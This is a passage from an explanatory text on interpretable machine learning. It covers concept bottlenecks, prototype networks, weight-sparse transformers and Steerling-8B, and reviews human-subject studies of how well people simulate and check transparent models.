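Suppose the second stage for the X-rays is

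severity = 0.5 + 2 × (bone spurs) + 1 × (narrowed joint)

and each concept score lies between 0 and 1. If the encoder gives an X-ray 0.1 for spurs and 0.9 for narrowing, the predicted severity is 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.9 = 1.6. A radiologist who can see spurs on the X-ray can change the first score to 1, and the prediction rises to 3.4. Researchers call such a correction an intervention. LIME and SHAP offer nothing like it, because their scores are not numbers that the model uses.

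The second stage in this example is as easy to read as Rudin's index card. But the encoder is an ordinary deep network, and nothing in the design explains why it scored the spurs at 0.1.

Designers can train the two stages separately or together. In joint training, the algorithm minimises

label error + λ × concept error

where λ determines how much the concepts count. If λ is small, training can lower the total by making the concept scores slightly less accurate but more useful for predicting the label.

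### Concept scores that carry extra information

Suppose the task is to say whether a handwritten digit is odd or even, and the only concept is "this is a 4". The images contain no 4s or 5s, and the other eight digits are equally common. The correct value of the concept is therefore always 0, which is no help with the task. But the encoder might produce these scores:

| Digits | Is it a 4? | Concept score | Rounded score | Prediction if scores above 0.03 mean "odd" |
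|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 2, 6, 8 | No | 0.02 | 0 | Even |
| 1, 3, 7, 9 | No | 0.04 | 0 | Odd |

The encoder predicts every concept label correctly, and its concept scores have an average squared error of only 0.001. The labels are unrelated to whether the digit is a 4, but the encoder also encodes whether it is a 4 in the second decimal place of the scores.

An intervention would make this model worse. Someone who saw that a 7 wasn't a 4 and corrected the score from 0.04 to 0 would change a right answer to a wrong one. Correcting every score this way would reduce the accuracy from 100% to 50%.

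Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, call this problem information leakage. In one of their cases, which is similar to the example above, the concepts are "4" and "5" and the dataset contains neither digit. They recommend comparing how well unrounded and rounded scores predict the label. If the unrounded scores do better, the concepts may be irrelevant to the task, and the designer should look for new ones.

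*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes a direct test for leakage, using artificial datasets whose concepts were deliberately uninformative about the label. Models with unrounded concept scores still reached high accuracy, which could only have come from leakage. With rounded scores, accuracy fell to about 50%, as expected with uninformative concepts.

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) measures leakage by comparing how much information the learned scores contain about the label with how much the correct concept values contain. In the digit example, the correct values contain 0 bits of information about whether the digit is odd, and the learned scores contain 1 bit, which is enough to determine the answer. The paper also distinguishes a second kind of leakage, in which the score for one concept contains information about another.

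### Repairs to concept bottlenecks

The obvious way to prevent leakage is to round the concept scores. According to *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, this makes leakage impossible by definition if the encoder learns the concepts independently of the task. But Mahinpei and colleagues think leakage may be a problem whatever form the concepts take.

The disagreement seems to be partly about what counts as leakage. Suppose the encoder sometimes mistakes a carelessly written 9 for a 4. In data without any 4s, every rounded "yes" for 4 comes from a 9, so a second stage trained on these outputs would learn that 4s are odd. Nobody trained the encoder to send that signal, but the prediction depends on something other than the concept. Designers can avoid this by training the second stage on the correct concept values instead of the encoder's output.

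Rounding also discards the encoder's uncertainty, since a bone spur score of 0.51 becomes the same as one of 0.99. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* proposes running the encoder many times with different units switched off at random, rounding the scores each time, and averaging the results. This prevented leakage on the artificial datasets, but on a digit task it did no better than simple rounding. Averaging unrounded scores gave higher accuracy, apparently because it allowed leakage again.

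Other designers have tried to keep the concepts separate by training their scores to be uncorrelated. Mahinpei and colleagues found that this doesn't completely prevent leakage, because a single score can still carry information about several concepts.

Another approach, the hybrid bottleneck, gives the extra information its own channel by passing the second stage some unlabelled values from the encoder along with the concept scores. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey of such designs, *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, that hybrids arose because strict bottlenecks lose accuracy when the chosen concepts omit something relevant. The side channel is opaque, but if the second stage is a weighted sum, a reader can at least see how much of each prediction came through it. Even with a side channel, the concept scores can still leak extra information.

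Leakage now has defenders too (*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, 2026). *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* mentions that scores with information about other concepts may help a model correct its own errors. That could be a good reason to tolerate leakage when users want only accurate labels, but a radiologist who plans to intervene needs each score to measure the concept it is named for.

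None of these repairs changes how the encoder finds the concepts. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues used post hoc methods to see which parts of the input affected each concept score. They found that the concepts didn't correspond to anything meaningful in the images. This evidence depends on the reliability of the post hoc methods, but the result has a plausible explanation. In the bird data that Koh and colleagues used, all birds of a species have the same concept labels. An encoder can therefore recognise the species from any part of the photograph and give the matching beak score, even if the beak is out of view. It would then be deriving the concepts from the species, the reverse of the order shown in the diagram.

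### Networks that compare images with stored examples

Prototype networks don't need concept labels. *This Looks Like That* (2019), by Chen, Li, Rudin and colleagues, introduced the best-known one, ProtoPNet. It classifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with stored parts of training images, so an explanation can take the form "this head looks like that head".

A deep network first turns the photograph into a grid, typically 7 by 7, with a list of numbers for each cell. Each prototype is a list of the same length, and training sets it equal to the list for an actual patch of a training image, which is why a user can see a picture of it. For each prototype, the network finds the cell with the smallest squared distance d² and computes

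similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The score for each species is a weighted sum of these similarities.

For example, suppose each list has only two numbers and a prototype is (1, 2). A cell with (1, 1) is at a squared distance of 1 and has a similarity of about 0.69. A cell with (4, 2) is at a squared distance of 9 and has a similarity of about 0.11. The prototype contributes the higher similarity, 0.69, times its weight. A reader can check this sum as easily as a linear model's, and can look at the two image patches. But the reader can't see why the deep network assigned those numbers to the patches, and so why it treats them as similar.

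In *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021), Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues tested whether image patches that the network treats as similar also look similar to people. In one experiment, they made small changes to a photograph so that a prototype showing a bird's head matched the bird's stomach. In the other, they used ordinary JPEG compression, which leaves slight traces that people rarely notice. These traces also affected which patches the network treated as similar. Unlike the deliberate changes in the first experiment, compression is routine. If one hospital compressed its scans more than another, a prototype network could match scans by hospital while the pictures it displayed appeared to show the same abnormality.

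One repair is to train the network on altered copies of each image. PIP-Net, which Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns to assign the same prototype to corresponding patches in two altered versions of an image. They report that its prototypes agree better with human vision. This training can teach a network to ignore changes the designers anticipate, such as shifts in colour, but it doesn't guarantee that the network will ignore others.

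The location of a match can be misleading too. Each cell of the grid contains information from well outside the corresponding patch, because every layer of the deep network mixes neighbouring areas. In 2023, Sacha, Jura and colleagues published a benchmark that measures how much a prototype's score depends on parts of the image outside the highlighted region. They also proposed a correction that worked in their own tests. Even with a perfect correction, a user would know only where the network found a match, not whether the match was due to shape, colour or texture.

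### Transformers with most weights set to zero

Concept bottlenecks and prototype networks add a readable stage to the end of an opaque network. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) instead tried to make the whole network easier to trace. They trained small language models on Python code while forcing nearly all the weights to be zero, so that each unit had only a few connections. They hoped this would reduce superposition, since a unit with few connections can't easily take part in many unrelated calculations.

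After every training step, their algorithm keeps the largest weights in each table, positive or negative, and sets the others to zero. It starts with a dense network and keeps fewer and fewer weights over roughly the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. The models also have one dense table, which adjusts the score of each possible next token (a word or piece of text) based only on the current one. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, this table has about 4.2 million entries, but the researchers didn't need to make it sparse because each entry has a plain meaning.

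To measure interpretability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each with a choice between two continuations. In one task, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, an algorithm searches for the smallest set of components, called a circuit, that can do the task when every other component is frozen at its average value. The target error is 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the right answer. The measure is the number of connections in the circuit, averaged over the tasks. The circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in a dense model that predicted code about equally well.

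The circuit for quotation marks has 12 components and 9 connections. An early layer produces one value that is positive for any opening quotation mark, and another that is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later, an attention head uses the first value to find the opening mark and copies the second, which determines the closing mark. The researchers spent about a day on each circuit they analysed by hand. The four main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so understanding the circuit doesn't explain what most of those connections are for.

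A circuit for nested lists led to a more demanding test. To decide whether to close one bracket or two, the model averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. Suppose, for simplicity, that the signal is 1 at each opening bracket and 0 elsewhere. In a text of 10 tokens, two opening brackets give an average of 0.2 and one gives 0.1, so a cut-off of 0.15 separates them. In a text of 40 tokens, two opening brackets average only 0.05, so the model should mistake a nested list for a flat one. Gao and colleagues confirmed that the full model, like dense models of similar ability, makes more mistakes on long lists. This is better evidence than finding a small circuit, because their account predicted errors that nobody had used to construct it.

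Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense models of comparable ability, partly because today's chips are designed to multiply dense matrices. Making a model sparser without making it larger makes it easier to interpret but worse at prediction. Widening it while keeping the same number of non-zero weights improves both, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They think the method is unlikely ever to produce frontier models, and suggest aiming for the level of GPT-3, a model from 2020.

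They also tried using a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the two together, with translators between their internal values. When they changed the sparse model's value for the type of quotation mark and translated that change for the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other mark. A similar test on another task had a weaker effect, and they describe the results as preliminary.

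Training a dense network and deleting weights afterwards would take much less compute, but it may not have the same benefit. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) found that pruning a vision transformer made its weights more modular but did not make its computation more modular.

### Checking the circuits and single weights

In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026), Drori repeated the main experiments on simple English stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits on two of three tasks. On the third, only some sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. The circuits also looked interpretable, but several tests suggested that they didn't describe what the full model was doing.

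In one test, Drori used the search algorithm to look for a circuit that the model was unlikely to contain, one that outputs "is" after a sentence about a man and "when" after one about a woman. The algorithm found a circuit with about 30 components that was right more than 95% of the time. A circuit for choosing correctly between "he" and "she" needed about 10. Because the algorithm can find a circuit even for a meaningless task, it may be building new behaviour out of parts of the model instead of uncovering behaviour that was already there.

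Another test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", which should continue with "him". A model can get this right by checking that Leo is male, or by checking that Mia is female and choosing the opposite. The second method is a shortcut that works only when the two people are of different sexes. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences about two people of different sexes, and many of the circuits used the shortcut. On sentences about two people of the same sex, these circuits were almost always wrong, but the full model was right 81% of the time. The two-sign rule for the alarm had the same weakness.

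Drori mostly set the deleted components to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues froze them at their average values. Drori acknowledges that using averages might have given more faithful circuits, but the circuit for "he" and "she" would then have had about 100 components. The criticism therefore applies to the search for small circuits and doesn't show that sparse training fails. Gao and colleagues concede that their circuits don't pass the strictest available test, which requires values with the same supposed meaning to be interchangeable.

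Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, examined one weight at a time instead of searching for circuits. They set a weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. For one weight, the rule was that the current word is "import" or "from".

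To test a rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied, and then only where it didn't. Suppose removing a weight raises the error by 0.0004. If restoring it where the rule applies leaves an increase of 0.00004, the rule recovers 90% of the effect. If restoring it everywhere else leaves an increase of 0.00038, those places account for 5%. A rule passed if it recovered at least 75% of the effect, the other places accounted for at most 25%, and the rule applied to no more than half of the text. To count as robust, it also had to hold up across ten new samples of text.

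| Model | Share of sampled non-zero weights with a robust rule |
|---|---|
| Sparse model from Gao and colleagues | 15.0% |
| Sparse model from Drori | 9.6% |
| Dense model from Drori | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 0.4% |

The comparison clearly favours sparse training, but at least 85% of the non-zero weights in even the best model had no robust rule. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out that their rules can only refer to nearby words, so some of these weights may have explanations that the method can't express. Even when a weight has a rule, the rule describes when the weight matters, not what it does.

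### A language model with a layer of concepts

Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable models, has applied the concept bottleneck to a much larger language model. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), Madsen, Ismail and colleagues describe Steerling-8B, which has about eight billion parameters. It learns by filling in masked words, and a layer of concepts sits between its transformer and its output. The model offers three kinds of attribution for any text it produces:

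- Input attribution measures how much the score for an output word changes when the model sees a mask in place of one of the input words.
- Concept attribution divides that score into a contribution from each named concept and a remainder.
- Training data attribution retrieves the training texts that the model represents most similarly to its output.

Madsen and colleagues note that similar training texts didn't necessarily cause the output. Input attribution can also miss causes. In the three-sign alarm example, if two signs are present, removing either one leaves the alarm on, so each gets a score of zero even though together they set it off.

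Under one proposed definition, a model is inherently interpretable if it meets five conditions. The concepts must be part of the computation that produces the output, and changing a concept must have the effect that its attribution predicts. Training must have included such changes. The description of each concept must be accurate, and the concepts together must account for at least a stated share of the prediction.

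The architecture guarantees the first two conditions for concepts. Because the output score is a sum, removing a contribution of 2 lowers the score by exactly 2. Training on masked words largely satisfies the third condition for input attribution, since the model is trained on inputs that contain masks. No architecture can guarantee the last two conditions, and for these the designers rely on extra training penalties and measurement. They give the example of leakage, where a concept labelled "sports" might also contain information about gender. The attribution would still be numerically exact.

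High coverage can be misleading as well. Suppose the concepts contribute 3.5 to the scores for both "goal" and "point", and the remainder adds 0.5 to "goal" and 0.1 to "point", for totals of 4.0 and 3.6. The concepts account for at least 87% of each score, but "goal" scores higher entirely because of the remainder. Explaining why the model ranks one word above another requires comparing the contributions to both.

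The concept labels come from other neural networks. Guide Labs used a language model to tag 44 million short passages, grouped the tags into more than 33,000 concepts, and trained another model to apply them to over a trillion tokens. When the company checked the labels, it counted one as successful if it scored at least 2 out of 5 for relevance, meaning the concept was at least minimally present. It used a language model for most of the scoring. Human raters gave slightly higher scores on smaller samples, and a separate study tested whether people could recognise the concepts. Even so, a lender using the model would depend on two other opaque models for the meaning of "credit risk" in its explanations.

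According to Madsen and colleagues, the concept layer carries a small penalty that stayed fixed as they increased computing power roughly a thousandfold, and the model's concepts became better aligned with human ones. They compared Steerling-8B with open models of similar size that had used about 2 to 16 times as much computing, and report that its average benchmark performance was within about 10% of theirs. If these results hold up, they are strong evidence against the idea that readable models must be much weaker. But Guide Labs built the model and the concept library, chose the measures of interpretability, and ran the tests itself. The most useful check would be for another team to look for hidden information in the concepts, as earlier researchers did with concept bottlenecks for images.

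### What each design leaves unexplained

The survey by Gao, Meng and colleagues groups these models with several other designs. In a Backpack language model, each word has a fixed set of vectors for its different senses, and the prediction is a weighted sum of them. A mixture-of-experts model sends each input to a few of its many subnetworks. Ordinary versions do this for efficiency, but some newer ones are designed to give each subnetwork a recognisable job.

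| Design | Readable by construction | Opaque without further analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck with a simple second stage | How the concept scores produce the label | How the encoder finds each concept |
| Hybrid bottleneck | How much comes from the concepts, if the second stage is a sum | The encoder and the side channel |
| Prototype network | The stored image parts and their weights | Why two image parts count as similar |
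| Weight-sparse transformer | Which components are connected | What the components and connections do |
| Steerling-8B | Each concept's contribution to a word's score | How the transformer produces the concepts and the remainder |
| Backpack language model | The word senses that make up the prediction | Why the model weights them as it does |
| Mixture of experts | Which subnetworks handled an input | What each subnetwork computes |

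The survey counts a method as intrinsically interpretable if its interpretable parts lie on the path to the output, so that changing them changes the result. This rules out an ordinary surrogate model, but the leaking digit model would qualify, because its label depends entirely on the score for "4". The survey also acknowledges that structure doesn't guarantee clear meaning, and that most of these designs have been tested only at small or moderate scale.

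An opaque part isn't always a problem. A neural additive model, which the survey also covers, replaces each curve of a GAM with a small neural network. The network for age has one input and one output, so a plot shows everything it can do, and nobody needs to understand its hidden units. An encoder that looks for bone spurs can't be plotted this way, because a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values.

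## Experiments on what people understand

A designer can guarantee that people can read part of a model, but not that they will understand it. Lipton's simulatability requires that a person can work through the whole model in reasonable time, so researchers can test it on people. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) argue in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* that nobody can measure interpretability directly. Experimenters can instead change a model or its display and measure what people can then do with it.

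### Apartment prices with the weights shown or hidden

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,800 people from Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. They registered their hypotheses before collecting the data. Participants estimated the prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York with help from a linear model. One version of the model used eight inputs, and the other used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area:

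price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

Some participants saw the weights and others saw only the predicted price. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and the two versions gave the same rounded price for all but one apartment. Differences in behaviour therefore came almost entirely from whether the weights were displayed.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants in five groups, one of which had no model. After ten practice apartments, participants with a model went through twelve more. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, so the model's prices for them were far too high.

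| Apartment | Two-input model's price | Actual price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bedroom, 1 bathroom, 925 square feet | $1,015,000 | $925,000 |
| 1 bedroom, 2 bathrooms, 750 square feet | $1,190,000 | $649,000 |
| 1 bedroom, 3 bathrooms, 726 square feet | $1,516,000 | None (invented apartment) |

The second experiment repeated the first with 750 new people and prices cut to a tenth, in case New York prices had confused participants from elsewhere. The next table gives approximate effects in standard deviations, calculated from the published test statistics and group sizes.

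| Comparison | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing the model's price: two visible weights against the other three groups with a model | 0.88 better | 0.98 better |
| Following the model on ordinary apartments: two visible weights against eight hidden ones | 0.06, not significant | 0.06, not significant |
| Rejecting the price of the three-bathroom apartment: visible against hidden weights | 0.19 worse | 0.34 worse |

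The first effect is large. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 81% of people who saw two weights guessed the model's price more accurately than the average person in the other groups. This supports the common belief that a short, visible model is easy to simulate.

But the people who saw all eight weights were the worst of the four groups at guessing the model's price, behind even those who saw no weights. At five seconds a step, a person could work out the eight-input model by hand in 80 seconds, so it is simulatable in principle. Most participants presumably estimated instead of calculating, and the extra numbers seem to have made their estimates worse.

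People who saw the model's two weights did not follow it more closely than people who had the eight-input black box. In the first experiment, they reported more confidence in the model, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, but the difference was not significant in the second experiment. On ordinary apartments, people with a model were more accurate than people without one, but they would have been more accurate still if they had copied its price.

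The most surprising result is that people who saw the weights stayed closer to the inflated price of about $1.5 million for the three-bathroom apartment. The published analysis implies a gap of about $37,000 in the first experiment, and about $7,000 on a price of $150,000 in the second. These differences are small, but they go against the usual argument that transparency helps people catch mistakes. On the two-bathroom apartment, people who saw the weights did not depart from the model significantly more or less than the others, but their estimates were further from the actual price. People with no model came closest to that price.

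### Guessing first, and a warning about odd apartments

In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated all twelve prices before they learned there was a model, then saw its predictions and revised their estimates. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues then calculated the weight of advice, which is the size of the revision divided by the difference between the first estimate and the model's prediction. Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and moves to $1 million has a weight of 0.5.

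The weight of advice did not differ significantly between people who saw two weights and people who had the eight-input black box. Calling the black box a "human expert" made no significant difference either. People who saw the weights were no longer noticeably worse than the others at rejecting the inflated prices.

In a pilot for this experiment, people estimated an apartment's price, saw the model's prediction, revised their estimate and went on to the next apartment. Those who saw two weights soon began to make first estimates close to the model's price. They had apparently learned how much a bathroom added to that price, which is better evidence of understanding than a high rating on a questionnaire.

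The researchers had two explanations for the harm in the first two experiments. People who saw a display full of numbers may not have noticed that the apartment was odd. They may also have anchored on their own guess at the model's price, which was more accurate, and therefore higher, when they could see the weights.

The fourth experiment, with 800 people and only the two-input model, removed the guessing step. Half of the participants also saw a red warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, visible weights again made people worse at rejecting the model's price, by about 0.37 standard deviations for the three-bathroom apartment, so anchoring on a guess can't be the whole explanation. With the warning, the difference was almost zero. For a second invented apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, the warning reduced the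 effect from about 0.35 to 0.16, which was no longer statistically significant.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues interpret this as evidence of information overload. That is plausible, but the warning also asked people to take the unusual layout into account when estimating the price. Some participants may have noticed the three bathrooms without any warning, seen that each one added $350,000, and accepted the model's price because it came with a reason. The warning would have corrected that mistake too. If so, the problem was that the explanation was persuasive, and simplifying the display would not solve it.

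The researchers suggest warning users about unusual cases, asking them for their own estimate first, and hiding the weights until someone wants to see them. They designed the odd apartments after seeing from the model's weights that it would overvalue extra bathrooms. That flaw would have been harder to find in a black box. Visible weights therefore helped the researchers find the model's weaknesses in advance, although they hindered participants judging one apartment after another.

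### Working through trees, sums and small networks

The apartment experiments varied the display of one kind of model, while Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) compared different kinds in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*. They recruited 1,000 people online and analysed the answers of the 930 who passed a simple addition test and said they had tried their best. Each person worked with a decision tree, a logistic regression and a very small neural network. The models had two to five inputs with meaningless names such as "a" and "b", so nobody could use outside knowledge.

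Participants first worked out a model's yes/no output for one input, then said what the output would be after a small change to one value. Slack and colleagues give the example of a defence lawyer who wants to check a client's risk score and then argue about how it would change if one fact were different.

The tree appeared as a diagram. For the other two models, people filled in a worksheet that told them what to multiply and add, with one page for each layer of the network. For the second question they could see their earlier calculations but had no blanks for new ones. (The text says the network had one hidden layer of three units, but the worksheet reproduced in the paper has two such layers.)

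| Model | Output correct | Output after a change correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Small neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 25% |

The order matches the usual ranking of models by transparency. The researchers conclude that trees and logistic regressions are interpretable in this sense and neural networks are not, because people did no better than chance at predicting the effect of a change to the network's input.

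However, beating chance is a low standard. If everyone who couldn't work through a model guessed, half of those guesses would be right. A score of 64% would then mean that only about 27% of people could work through the logistic regression, compared with 54% for the tree and 20% for the network. That is even with a high school education and step-by-step instructions, which all participants had, so a bank that calls its logistic model transparent should not assume that most customers could check a decision by hand.

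Logistic regression and the network did not differ significantly on the first question. This makes sense, because both worksheets consisted of multiplying and adding, though the network's was longer. They differed when people had to predict the effect of changing an input. In a logistic regression, people only had to multiply the change by one weight and add the result to the old total. In the network, the change passed through several units, any of which might switch on or off. The result fits Räz's view that linear models are easy to grasp because the same change always has the same effect.

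Slack and colleagues also counted the operations a computer performs to get each output. People took longer when there were more operations, and some spent over half an hour on a network. According to the abstract, accuracy also fell as the count rose, but the results show this clearly only for trees. Nobody could reliably work through the largest networks, which needed more than 100 operations. No tree or logistic regression in the study needed that many, so the experiment can't establish whether people failed because the model was a network or because the calculation was long.

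### Which kinds of complexity slow people down

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, used only one kind of model, a set of if-then rules, and changed its features one at a time. They wrote the rules by hand to resemble learned ones, and had them recommend meals or medicines for aliens so that participants could not rely on prior knowledge. Participants had to find a recommendation that fitted the rules, check someone else's recommendation, or say whether a change in the facts would affect whether a recommendation was right.

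The researchers recruited 900 people from Mechanical Turk and kept the 367 who passed a set of practice questions. The table shows how much each feature added to the time people took to answer correctly.

| Change to the rules | Extra time |
|---|---|
| One more newly defined concept | About 6 seconds |
| One more item in each rule's output | 1.6 to 2.4 seconds |
| One more rule | 1.0 to 1.2 seconds |
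| One more repetition of a condition | 0.9 to 1.9 seconds, not significant |

A newly defined concept is a combination of conditions that the rules use more than once. The rules can give it a name, such as "bad mood" for "grumpy or tired", or spell it out each time. Participants were 8 to 13 seconds faster when the concept was spelled out, although most programmers would expect a name to help. This may be because participants had to look up the name's meaning on another line.

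This result is relevant to neural networks as well as rules, because each hidden unit is a new concept that later calculations use. The alarm network had one hidden unit, and readers had to work out that it meant "all clear" before they could understand the rest. If people need six more seconds for each concept that comes with a definition, they presumably need longer for hidden units, which have none, though the experiment did not test this directly.

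None of the changes to the rules had a significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues think this is because they told people to put accuracy before speed, so harder rules slowed them down instead of causing errors. They had also excluded people who failed the practice questions. The kind of question did affect accuracy. In five of the six experiments, people were significantly less accurate when answering questions about a change in the facts than when finding a recommendation. They were usually slower on those questions too.

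A model's layout can matter too, even if its logic stays the same. According to Lage and colleagues, Huysmans and colleagues found in 2011 that people judging credit applications preferred decision tables to other forms and were more accurate with them. A table can express the same decisions as a tree or a list of rules. If people in an experiment find trees easier than rules, the reason may therefore be that the tree was shown as a diagram and the rules as a block of text.

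People also seem to accept some opacity in return for a shorter model. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Partially Interpretable Estimators (PIE)*, combined a GAM with a correction from an unreadable ensemble of trees. They showed 57 students several models and asked how easy each was to understand. The students rated a model with six readable terms and a correction worth 10% of the prediction almost as easy to understand as a linear model with seven inputs, and easier than a fully readable one with 14. The ratings fell when the correction made up 40% of the prediction, and some students called that model vague and less trustworthy.

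The differences were small, and the students rated the models but didn't have to use them. In the first apartment experiment, the people who saw two weights also gave the model higher confidence ratings, but those ratings did not predict what they did. The survey by Wang and colleagues is evidence about which models people will accept, but it doesn't establish which ones they understand.

### Glass boxes against black boxes with explanations

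Rudin's advice to replace black boxes assumes that people will understand the replacement better. Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It's Just Not That Simple*, tested this with two public policy tasks. The tasks were to identify Portuguese students at risk of failing and to estimate house values near Seattle so that tax assessors would know which homes to inspect. For each task, they trained two interpretable kinds of model and two black boxes, and gave some users of the black boxes SHAP explanations.

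Participants had to predict how a model would classify a particular student or house, and to name the input that contributed most to a given output. For each policy task, the researchers collected 160 observations each for the black boxes and the interpretable models. There was no significant difference in how well people understood the two types, though the black boxes had the highest scores on both questions in both settings.

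This doesn't prove that the two types are equally easy to understand. With groups of 160, a true difference of about ten percentage points could easily fail to reach significance. People can also answer the first question without knowing anything about the model, because anyone who reads that a student has failed several courses before can guess that a sensible model will flag that student. Bell and colleagues deliberately define explainability by whether people can predict and understand a model's output, not by whether they know how the model works. By that definition, a black box that behaves as people expect is easy to explain. A test of explainability therefore has to check whether people still predict the model correctly when it does something unexpected, as the pricing model did with extra bathrooms.

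The second question exposed a weakness in decision trees. When asked for the most important input, people who saw a tree diagram often chose the input tested at the top, whether or not it was right. The mistake is understandable, because every path through the tree starts there. For example, the tree for "if x1 is present, copy x2; otherwise copy x3" tests x1 first. When all three inputs are present, removing x1 leaves the output at yes, because x3 is also present, but removing x2 changes it to no. A reader can therefore follow every step of a fully visible model correctly and still misjudge which input mattered.

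Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, included explanations made of random numbers as a control, which most such studies lack. Their 796 participants, also from Mechanical Turk, saw bar charts for two models that predicted the prices of Airbnb listings in New York. One model was trained on New York listings and the other on Los Angeles listings, and participants had to choose which would be more accurate.

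Some participants saw charts from linear models trained with the lasso or with ridge regression, which penalises squared weights. Others saw SHAP scores for a black box or the random numbers. One version of the data had 19 numerical inputs, and a second added eight inputs, most of them yes/no categories.

| Explanation | Correct, 19 inputs | Correct, 27 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 49.5% | 60.2% |
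| Linear model (ridge) | 55.1% | 46.7% |
| Linear model (lasso) | 54.1% | 54.3% |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% |

People shown random explanations chose correctly 60.2% of the time on the second version. Dinu and colleagues suspect that people ignored the charts and chose the model with the smaller error on the listing they saw, despite instructions not to. That strategy would be right in five of the ten comparisons with 19 inputs and six of the ten with 27, almost exactly how often people with random charts were right. Without this control, the 69.5% for SHAP would look like a gain of nearly 20 points over guessing, but it was only about 9 points better than the result for random charts.

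A ridge model gave the best results on the first version of the data but the worst on the second, where it did worse than random numbers. So neither "use a linear model" nor "use SHAP" was good advice for both versions. Which listing people saw also affected their success more than almost any other factor, and with only ten listings, a different selection might have changed the ranking.

### Data scientists looking for planted errors

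Most people who read GAM curves or SHAP plots at work are data scientists. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) interviewed six data scientists about common problems with data. They then planted those problems in a dataset about American incomes and watched eleven data scientists try to find them. Six used a GAM, and five used SHAP with an ensemble of boosted trees that was about as accurate as the GAM.

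For example, the researchers changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age in the data. This is a common way to fill in missing values, and here it made the predicted chance of a high income jump at 38. They also entered the same kind of job under three names, "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt".

| Problem | Data scientists who identified it |
|---|---|
| Data from 1994 might not suit the present | 10 of 11 |
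| Wrongly classified people could suggest improvements to the model | 8 of 11 |
| False ages of 38 | 4 of 11 |
| Two inputs with the same information about education | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary categories for working hours | 3 of 11 |
| One kind of job under three names | 1 of 11 |

The data scientists did best on problems they could spot from general knowledge, such as whether data from 1994 still apply. They did worse on most of the problems that they had to find in the plots. Only four worked out why the prediction jumped at age 38, even though the researchers had asked directly about the relationship between age and income. One of the researchers was Caruana, whose pneumonia study had shown that a GAM's curves can expose errors to people who know the method and the data well. The results from these eleven data scientists suggest that less prepared readers will miss many such errors.

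Kaur and colleagues also surveyed 197 data scientists. Few could accurately describe what the plots showed, even with a tutorial. Many trusted the tools because they were publicly available and produced convincing pictures. Participants tended to favour deploying a model even after noticing suspicious things about it, and even when the researchers showed them manipulated explanations that made no sense. More experienced data scientists were less likely to do this.

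This over-trust affected both tools. The GAM's curves described the model exactly, but its users read meanings into them that weren't there, just as the SHAP users did with their plots. A reader who misunderstands what the vertical axis measures can misread even an exact curve. Participants performed better with one tool than the other, but groups of five and six are too small to rank glass boxes against post hoc explanations in general.

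### Simulation, error detection and reliance

The results are most consistent for simulation. People did better with two visible weights than with eight, and better with trees than with small networks. None of the experiments varied only the number of layers, so they don't isolate its effect. Models were usually hard to use because of the amount of arithmetic or the number of new ideas. The null result from Bell and colleagues seems to conflict with these findings, but their participants could often have predicted the output from common sense. Participants in the experiment by Slack and colleagues couldn't do this because the inputs were called "a" and "b".

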